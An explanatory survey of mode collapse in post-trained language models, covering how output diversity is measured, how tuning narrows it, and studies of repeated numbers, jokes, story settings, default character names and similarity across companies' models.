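# Mode collapse in post-trained language models and the homogenisation of what their users receive

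## What mode collapse means and how it is measured

A language model shows mode collapse when it concentrates its probability on a few responses even though many would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where five separate requests for a joke about coffee all return the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". The joke is fine, so someone who asks once has no reason to suspect a problem. The web overview *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that the loss is visible only when many outputs are compared, which partly explains why it persists.

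A narrow range of responses counts as mode collapse only when many different responses would be acceptable. A model asked for the capital of France should put nearly all its probability on Paris. But a request for a joke, a character's name or a plan for a small business has thousands of reasonable answers, and an assistant that returns the same few gives them to everyone who asks. Determining whether people's own writing and ideas then become more alike requires evidence about people as well as models.

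### How a model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response ends. Each response is therefore a random sample, and the same prompt can produce a different one each time. But if one token has a very high probability at each step, the whole response will often repeat. For example, if each of the 50 tokens in a joke has a probability of 99%, the model produces that joke word for word about 60% of the time.

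Temperature is a setting by which the software divides every score before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1, these become roughly 52%, 28% and 20% at temperature 2, and roughly 91%, 7% and 2% at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Many systems also apply a cut-off known as top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before the draw.

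Raising the temperature has a limited effect on repetition. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among options with stated probabilities and examined the scores behind its choices. The gap between the two highest scores ran from 3.75 to more than 16, depending on the task. The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 14 makes the first option about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. Restoring a 70/30 split would then take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's service allows a maximum of 2, at which the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. In longer texts, a high temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely.

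### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) describes such models as predicting the distribution of text that might follow any opening. On the web, a request for a joke might be followed by any of many jokes, or by a complaint about the person asking, and a base model spreads its probability over all of these. This makes it varied and rather awkward to use. Olmo 3, a family of models whose weights and training data are public, is a well-documented example. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed its 7-billion-parameter version from one training stage to the next. The base model's main training run covered 6 trillion tokens.

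Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with example responses, written by people or other models. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developers used about 2.3 million examples produced by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

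Preference tuning comes next. A rater, human or machine, compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict such ratings, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. They normally add a KL penalty, of strength β, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, the model this stage started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Think was trained with DPO on roughly 200,000 pairs.

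Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For Olmo 3 Think, this stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. The order of the stages is a convention, and Olmo 3 also has "RL-Zero" versions, which apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Comparing such models lets researchers investigate which stage of post-training removes variety.

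### Where the term comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced a method that trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. They warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) lists this among the main ways such networks fail. By the time of Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the problem was also called mode collapse. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator might produce several pictures of the same dog from different angles.

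In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. A distribution of handwritten digits has at least one peak for each numeral, and a collapsed generator might produce only sevens and ones. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name "mode collapse" to this sampling from only a few of the peaks.

Researchers use "mode collapse" for a similar symptom in language models, but the mechanism is different. The image generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) favours whatever the discriminator currently rates as most realistic, and often switches to another kind of output once the discriminator has caught up. Preference tuning involves no such contest. The standard of comparison also differs. A GAN is supposed to reproduce the distribution of its training data, so a missing mode is an error, whereas an assistant is not meant to reproduce the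 web in its original proportions.

Researchers have to choose what to compare an assistant with. One option is its base model. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, counts a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in the spread of its outputs as mode collapse. Another option is an explicit target, such as a fair coin or the answers that people gave in a survey. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of target, so a model can also err by being too varied. The choice matters because an assistant can be far less varied than its base model and still be close to the human distribution, if the base model spread probability over irrelevant text.

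Mode collapse is easily confused with model collapse, which is the loss of rare content when developers train models repeatedly on text or images that earlier models made. Model collapse takes several generations of training, while mode collapse can appear in a single model trained once. The two can compound each other. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), a mathematical study of a simplified image generator, finds that retraining on generated images worsens a loss of variety already present in the first generation.

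Homogenisation is growing similarity in what different people receive, write or think. Because it is a property of a population, a collapsed model with only one user does not cause it. A population can also become more alike for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shared school syllabus.

### Measures of variety

The simplest measures apply when answers fall into clear categories, like numbers or names. If a model gives answer *i* with probability *pᵢ*, its entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. The collision probability, Σ *pᵢ*², is the chance that two independent responses are the same. Its reciprocal is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. The exponential of entropy is also an effective number, but it gives more weight to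 rare answers.

Total variation distance measures how far a model's output distribution is from a target distribution. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the target is 70/30 and the model always gives the first option, the distance is 0.30. A model that varies too much can also be far from the target, so a large distance does not by itself establish collapse.

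The table applies these measures to two imaginary models with 100 possible answers each. For total variation distance, the target is an even spread.

| Measure | All 100 answers equally likely | One answer at 78%, the other 99 sharing 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 4.61 | 1.54 |
| Exponential of entropy | 100 | 4.7 |
| Collision probability | 1% | 61% |
| Effective number of answers | 100 | 1.6 |
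| Total variation distance from an even spread | 0 | 0.77 |

Both models can produce all 100 answers, so a count of distinct answers in a long enough run would find no difference between them.

Measuring repetition in real data requires deciding which answers count as the same. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March 2023. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and removing opening phrases and formatting differences left 128. When they also grouped different wordings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008 responses. The five most common jokes appeared 140, 122, 121, 119 and 79 times. They contribute 6.8% to the collision probability, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the jokes. Including the rarer jokes brings the total to at most 10%. ChatGPT was therefore about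 as repetitive as if it had 10 to 14 jokes and told each equally often.

Researchers use embeddings to compare thousands of stories, because sorting them by hand is impractical and two 500-word stories almost never match exactly. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Karouzos and colleagues compute semantic diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are unrelated. A diversity score near 0 means that the responses all have much the same meaning.

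The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. The similarities are arranged in a square table and divided by the number of responses. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how many independent directions the texts spread into). It is 1 if all responses are identical and equals the number of responses if none resembles another. If 16 responses consist of two unrelated stories, each told eight times, the Vendi score is 2 and the average distance is 0.53. With four unrelated stories, each told four times, the score doubles to 4 but the distance rises only to 0.80. The Vendi score is therefore easier to interpret, though it can never exceed the number of responses drawn, which was 16 per request in the Olmo 3 study.

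Lexical diversity concerns wording alone. Most measures of it count distinct n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Raw counts depend on text length, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws, which is *V*(1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*T*) for *T* draws from a vocabulary of *V* items. They average the result over runs of one to five tokens.

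Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the lexical diversity score of Olmo 3 rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have suggested that the responses had become more varied. Embedding-based measures may also rate essays for and against the same tax as similar because they share a subject, so Karouzos and colleagues add a classifier that detects whether one response implies or contradicts another. Scores also depend on the embedding model and the temperature (0.6 in this study), so comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

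All these measures can apply to repeated answers to one request or to answers across different requests. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially one answer per request, but its answers to a thousand different requests may differ in every way. Conversely, answers to different requests may share a template. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes about cats, physics students and machine learning, the jokes were different, but the examples they print all consist of a question beginning with "why" and a short answer. Measuring repeated answers to any one of those requests would not reveal this similarity. Similarity across requests may well matter more to people who use assistants in their work, who rarely send identical requests.

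### From one model to two users

Collision probability is the chance that two users who send a model the same request receive the same answer. If the model has 100 equally likely answers, that chance is 1 in 100. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of the answers were 42. At that rate, the chance that two users both receive 42 is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%, and matches on other numbers can only raise the collision probability. A class of 30 pupils contains 435 possible pairs. If every pupil sent the request, about 4 pairs would match under the even distribution and about 265 under the concentrated one.

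The calculation assumes identical requests, but real users word things differently, bring their own earlier conversations, documents and instructions, and sometimes use another company's model. For different requests, the chance of a match is Σ *pᵢqᵢ*, where *p* and *q* are the distributions that the two requests produce. If one wording leads to 42 in 78% of cases and another leads to 37 just as often, with the remainder spread evenly, the two users match only 0.4% of the time. That is less often than with a uniformly random model, even though each user faces a badly collapsed one. How far mode collapse homogenises a population therefore depends on whether different requests make the same answer most likely.

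Even in simple cases, the evidence is mixed on whether varying the prompt makes a model's answers more varied. Jang and colleagues varied the wording of survey questions and the order of the options from call to call. The answers became more varied, which cut the distance between simulated and real survey results by 21%. But when Jentzsch and Kersting asked for a joke in ten different wordings, 25 jokes still made up 91% of the responses. The formula also ignores that users edit, reject and combine what they receive, so it can overstate how similar their results are. It understates similarity in other cases because it counts only exact matches. If two people receive stories with the same plot and moral but no sentence in common, the formula treats the stories as different.

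## Repeated numbers, names and stories in chatbot output

Mode collapse is easiest to measure in random choices, because the ideal distribution is obvious. A fair coin, for example, should come up heads half the time. Stories, invented people and jokes have no ideal distribution, so researchers compare them with human writing, training data or the output of other models.

### Random choices

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one of 100 numbers, it answered 42 in 78% of cases and gave only 15 different numbers in total. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases, and asked to flip a coin, it answered heads in 85%. Its answers were more varied when it picked a letter of the alphabet, where it chose G in 47% of cases.

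When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When they ruled out 7 in the smaller range, it answered 3 in 71%. GPT-4o never gave a forbidden number, but it concentrated on another one, so the repetition is not just a quirk of 42, which is a famous joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

The researchers also tried stating the probabilities they wanted. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. When they asked for 1 and 5 equally often, and never 2, 3 or 4, it always answered 1.

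Stating the probabilities made the 70/30 problem worse. Without them, the score for A was 6.5 higher than the score for B, which makes A about 665 times as likely. With them, the gap grew to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1, although the requested odds were 7 to 3. Jang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o treats the instruction as identifying a single answer. That would be sensible if the task were to guess the result of a 70/30 draw, because always guessing A is right more often than mixing the guesses.

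Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either. One prompt had GPT-4o write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Uniformly random numbers would give A about 70% of the time, but the numbers GPT-4o wrote in this task all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Five other models also failed to choose numbers evenly from 1 to 100. The table gives the results Jang and colleagues published in July 2026, based on 200 requests to each model.

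| Model | Most common answer | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 was much more varied than the rest. It came fairly close to the 70/30 target, giving one option in 77% of its answers, so a tuned model can avoid complete collapse on such tasks. But newer models are not always more varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released more than a year after GPT-4o, gave the same number every time.

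### Base models and tuned models

Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three open models on five tasks with stated target probabilities. On average, the tuned version of each model was further from the target, with mean total variation distance rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The tuned version could still be closer on individual tasks. For example, the tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split, while its base model missed by 0.15. According to public descriptions, Mistral 7B went through SFT but no RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

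The base models saw three worked examples before each question and the tuned models saw none, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers added the examples because base models do not reliably follow instructions alone.

A second experiment used the same prompt throughout. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the tuned model's, then added different proportions of the difference back to the base model. With none of the difference added, Qwen2.5 was 0.198 from the target. Adding all of it increased the distance to 0.459, and adding 125% increased it to 0.519. The distance also rose for the SFT version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. It did not rise for Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further from the same Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of tokens that were not instructions and responses.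 That model scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model.

In Olmo 2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so these figures do not show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues is more useful for that question.

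These results come from samples, which are noisy. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead calculated the probability of each number directly from the models' scores. In all 15 pairs of small open models, tuning moved the distribution over the numbers 1 to 30 further from uniform. Gemma 3 4B changed most, with its distance from uniform rising from 0.135 to 0.966, out of a maximum of 0.967. The tuned version put more than 99.9% of its probability on 17. SmolLM2 1.7B changed least, from 0.145 to 0.260.

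The number whose probability rose most after tuning differed between models, and the base model's preference did not predict it well. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 18%, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99%. Across models, tuned versions almost never picked the first or last number in the range and largely avoided multiples of 10, which base models chose about as often as other numbers.

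Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, find a closer link to the base model. They tested Olmo 2 and Tulu 3, another openly documented model, on 15 random-choice tasks, starting each answer in 100 different ways, from playful ("drum roll...") to formal. The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening. After SFT, the choices were nearly the same whatever the opening, and they closely matched what the base model produced after one of the openings. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the same options.

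The two findings are compatible, because Ansari used one prompt for each base model, whereas Samanta and colleagues searched 100 openings for the one that best matched the tuned model. The tuned model's habits may well exist somewhere in the base model, but that does not make them predictable.

Rewording a question can have a large effect on a tuned model's answers, even if the way an answer begins no longer matters after tuning. Jang and colleagues asked four small tuned models five open-ended survey questions, such as what the most important problem is. Paraphrasing the question from call to call raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers (the exponential of entropy) by about 2.7. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

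### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

GPT-4o could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one answer per call, including several that pointed out the bias and asked for a correction. The average distance from the target ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked instead for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities themselves, the distance fell to 0.03 in both cases. The other five models in the table above could also produce accurate lists.

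GPT-4o wrote nearly the same list of 20 answers in nearly the same order each time, although any one list might look like 20 random draws. It seems to have constructed a sequence with the right proportions. This helps one person who wants a balanced set of answers, but it helps much less when two people each ask for a list and use the first item, because they will usually get the same one.

The difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it matters for silicon sampling, in which researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They typically give the model a short description of a person, ask a survey question, repeat this for many imaginary people and count the answers. Jang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 imaginary respondents defined by race, sex, age, education, income and political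 party. The resulting distributions differed from the real survey results by 0.46 on average. Asking the model once for the distribution of public opinion reduced the difference to 0.22.

To see why the first method did so badly, the researchers took 100 combinations of respondent and question and repeated each one 50 times. In 57 of them, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A real person might be just as consistent, but a description with six attributes fits many people who disagree with each other, and GPT-4o gives them all the same opinion.

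Matching the imaginary respondents to the people who had answered each question did not help (the distance was 0.48). A lack of information about public opinion does not fully explain the problem either. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, their distance from the survey results was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated answers.

### Stories about lighthouse keepers

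In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for names, places and professions that recur across chatbots' stories. In April 2026 they collected 20,000 stories from four small models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave each model five versions of a very open request, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each.

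About 51% of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 48% contained the word "keeper". In a typical example from Gemini, a man called Elias has looked after a lighthouse for forty years, and its lamp is a captured nebula that signals to the stars. Of Claude's stories, 56% were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno identified 11 words, at least one of which appeared in 88.3% of the stories in the collection. They are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one place (lighthouse) and seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). The figure slightly overstates the repetition, because the researchers chose the words for being common in these same stories, and a mayor or a baker could appear in many kinds of plot. The lighthouse is stronger evidence of repetition, since this single unusual setting appears in half the stories.

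Each name came mostly from one model. Nearly all the Maras came from GPT-5.4 Mini, most of the Eliases from Gemini and most of the Elaras from Olmo. Claude rarely used any of the three, but it mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), a larger study of 20 models, put the average chance that two characters share a first name at 7.3%.

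Human writers use these words far less. In a collection of 272,600 stories posted to a Reddit writing forum, 0.09% mentioned a lighthouse. However, the forum's members were responding to specific prompts, which made their stories more varied. To measure how repetitive people are without such prompts, researchers would have to ask thousands of them simply to write a story.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched for the source of the words. They compared the generated stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The table shows how often four of the words appear per million words of text.

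| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's web data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The post-training data is clearly the best match, especially for Elara, a name almost absent from the novels. Other models generated many of Olmo 3's training examples, so some of these names may already have been common in those models' output. But even in the post-training data, the words are far rarer than in the generated stories. Of the 78,958 stories Hamilton and Mimno found there, only 3,053, or about 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

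These counts show that the models do not simply use names and settings about as often as they appeared in training. Something made a small part of the data much more influential than the rest. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are both common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves lighthouse keepers. They did not test this.

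The level of detail in the requests could also explain some of the gap. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about video games, cartoons and Japanese media, which people presumably asked for in some detail, while the generated stories all came from requests with no detail. If the 11 words are much more common in training examples with equally open requests, the model may be copying those examples fairly faithfully. Hamilton and Mimno do not break down their count by how detailed the request was.

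The role of preference tuning is also unclear. For training examples that pair a preferred response with a rejected one, the researchers counted only the preferred response. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, those comparisons would not push the model towards lighthouses. The most direct test would be to retrain Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories and see whether lighthouse keepers disappear from its stories. That would not settle the question for Claude, Gemini and GPT, whose training data is not public.

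### Invented experts

The story experiment repeated almost identical requests. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found that the same names also recur when the requests differ. They wrote 30 prompts that each called for one fictional expert, such as a marine biologist, a historian of ancient Rome or the lead author of an imaginary paper, and another 30 that each called for two. They ran all 60 on nine versions of Claude between March and May 2026 and counted how often the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared.

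| Claude version, in order of release | Elena Vasquez, when asked for one expert | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together, when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

Each version was tested on only 30 prompts, so the uncertainty is large. A result of 66% is consistent with an underlying rate of about 49% to 81%, and a result of 6% with a rate of about 2% to 21%. The drop after Sonnet 4 is therefore real, but the ups and downs among later versions may be noise. Brzozowski and Chung describe the decline as steady, which does not fit the 30% for Opus 4.5.

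Brzozowski and Chung also describe the name's decline as active suppression, meaning that Anthropic deliberately trained it away. They infer this from the decline itself, which ordinary changes in training data could also have caused. A similar change had happened before, when Elena Vasquez replaced an earlier default, Elena Rodriguez. They also report that the first name Priya displaced Elena in later versions. A decline in one name does not show that the names became more varied, just as GPT-4o's answers did not become random when it stopped answering 42.

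They also claim that Claude produces the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together far more often than chance would predict. The evidence is moderate. In Sonnet 4's responses about two experts, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% and Marcus Chen in 30%. Independent choices would put them together in 18% of responses, close to the actual 23%. Over all nine versions, the pair appeared in about 26 of 270 responses, roughly twice what independent choices would produce.

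Other companies' models had different default names. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its expert Aris Thorne in 93% of responses, a higher share than any version of Claude gave to a single name. The GPT models used Elara Voss most often, but in at most 23% of responses.

Brzozowski and Chung found the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen outside chatbot conversations, as heroes of self-published novels, satisfied customers in website testimonials, and the resident volcanologists on a Spanish-language site about volcanoes. Some website templates include the names as placeholder text, so a site owner can publish them without using AI. The researchers found most of these pages by searching for the names, so the examples do not show how common such pages are.

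They also counted the pages on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, where the surnames of these invented experts appeared together. The monthly count rose sharply from December 2025 to a peak of 62 in April 2026, while the count for a comparison group of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11. However, they collected up to three pages of search results for each query about the invented experts and only one for each comparison query, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

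The evidence from Zenodo, CERN's research repository, is stronger because the researchers did not search for the names. They searched for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 fake papers. The papers claimed publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but Zenodo had registered nearly all of them in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, which is under 5% of the total. Most of the other common author names were not ones the researchers had identified as model defaults. Still, whoever produced the papers evidently kept the model's default name many times.

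### From the first joke study to newer models

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Jentzsch and Kersting found it repeating the same 25 jokes. Four jokes made up half of the responses, and the most common was about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field". These uneven frequencies count against one possible explanation, that OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list, since random picks from a list would have produced each joke about equally often.

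All 25 repeated jokes already existed on the web and worked as jokes. ChatGPT could produce new ones when the request named a topic, but they were often worse. When asked for a joke about cats, it explained that a cat had put its paw in the air to catch a snowflake. The answer had the form of a joke but no punchline.

Newer models can be less repetitive when the request includes specific material. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) includes jokes that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about a headline on the EU's attempt to regulate AI. In Gemini's joke, killer robots are stuck on a cookie consent notice, while Claude's suggests that an algorithm ghost-wrote the whole plan. These are single examples, so they don't show how often each model would repeat itself if many people sent the same headline.

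Two studies from the second half of 2026 repeated more practical requests. One of them, *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, September 2026), gave 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, 112 everyday writing tasks such as emails and workplace messages. The researchers collected up to ten responses per task and measured how often a model began them with the same five words. This is a narrow test, because two emails to the same person may reasonably open with the same greeting, and a slight rewording counts as a different opening. The researchers also found higher lexical diversity than in human writing for every model and every type of text. Writing can therefore seem formulaic even when its vocabulary is varied.

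*Ask Again* (2026), from November, put the same questions repeatedly to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. Two answers to the same question were identical in at most 0.062% of cases, but the lists in them were often much more alike. The study compared the lists using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two ranked lists are the same. For answers from the same version of the model, the overlap was 0.953 for ChatGPT and 0.685 for Gemini.

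## Similar answers from models made by different companies

Repetition within a model is poor evidence of agreement between models, because users of different products still receive different answers if each company's model repeats a different one. In the random-number tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both favoured 42, so a user of GPT-4o and a user of Gemini would both receive it about 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most repetitive of the three, but it always answered 47, so its answer could match GPT-4o's at most 22% of the time.

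### Everyday requests sent to more than 70 models

Much of the debate about this agreement concerns *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for short English requests that allow many good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests. About 58% ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and 15% ask for ideas.

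The similarity tests used only 100 requests. Jiang and colleagues sent each one 50 times to more than 70 models, at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9, and report detailed results for 25 of them. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model from January 2025 and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

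Some responses from different companies' models also shared wording. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The paper's example of two models producing identical mottos is weaker evidence because both models belong to the Qwen family.

For each request, the researchers also pooled the 1,250 responses from the 25 models and picked the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas a single model could have supplied all 50 if every model had its own distinctive answer.

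Rewording a request made responses only slightly less similar. In a test of 42 models, the average similarity between responses was 0.821 when the requests had the same wording and 0.781 when they were paraphrases of each other.

Changing the sampling settings did not remove the repetition either. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, and raised the temperature to 2. They report that 61% of response pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8, and conclude that developers need to change how they train models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about others. They add that human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity over ordinary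 sampling.

### How similar two different ideas look

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two genuinely different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them.

Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original responses of 43 of the models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when Claude Fable 5 sorted the responses by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

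The lowest average similarities between different companies' models are at about the same level, so they may reflect little more than the models answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues find that part of the effect remains, because the original paper's pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as their own different-idea pairs. However, that comparison uses the 61% figure from the min-p test, which measures repetition within a single model, so it cannot show how much agreement between models remains.

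*Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) has the same problem. It reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between the Phi, Qwen and Llama families when they retell proverbs, but the proverb already determines much of the content.

Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described two clusters of responses, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the 2,150 time metaphors from the 43 models, 90% contained a river and only 3% involved weaving. They then collected 750 more metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 81% contained a river and 14% a weaver.

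The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more alike. If two people each asked a different one of the 15 newer models, both would get an answer involving a river about 64% of the time.

However, of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, time produced the least variety within each model. People may also tend to compare time to a river, a metaphor in use since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers to three prompts for comparison, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

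Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after this critique appeared. The revised version still describes two clusters, still uses unrelated responses as the baseline and includes no human-written responses for comparison.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three tests of divergent thinking to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses of an everyday object such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

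For the main comparison, the researchers kept seven models, each from a different company, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. They scored originality automatically, using distances in meaning between words. They also measured how much answers differed from model to model and from person to person. Higher numbers in the table mean more original or more varied answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
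|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people, but their answers were much closer together on every test.

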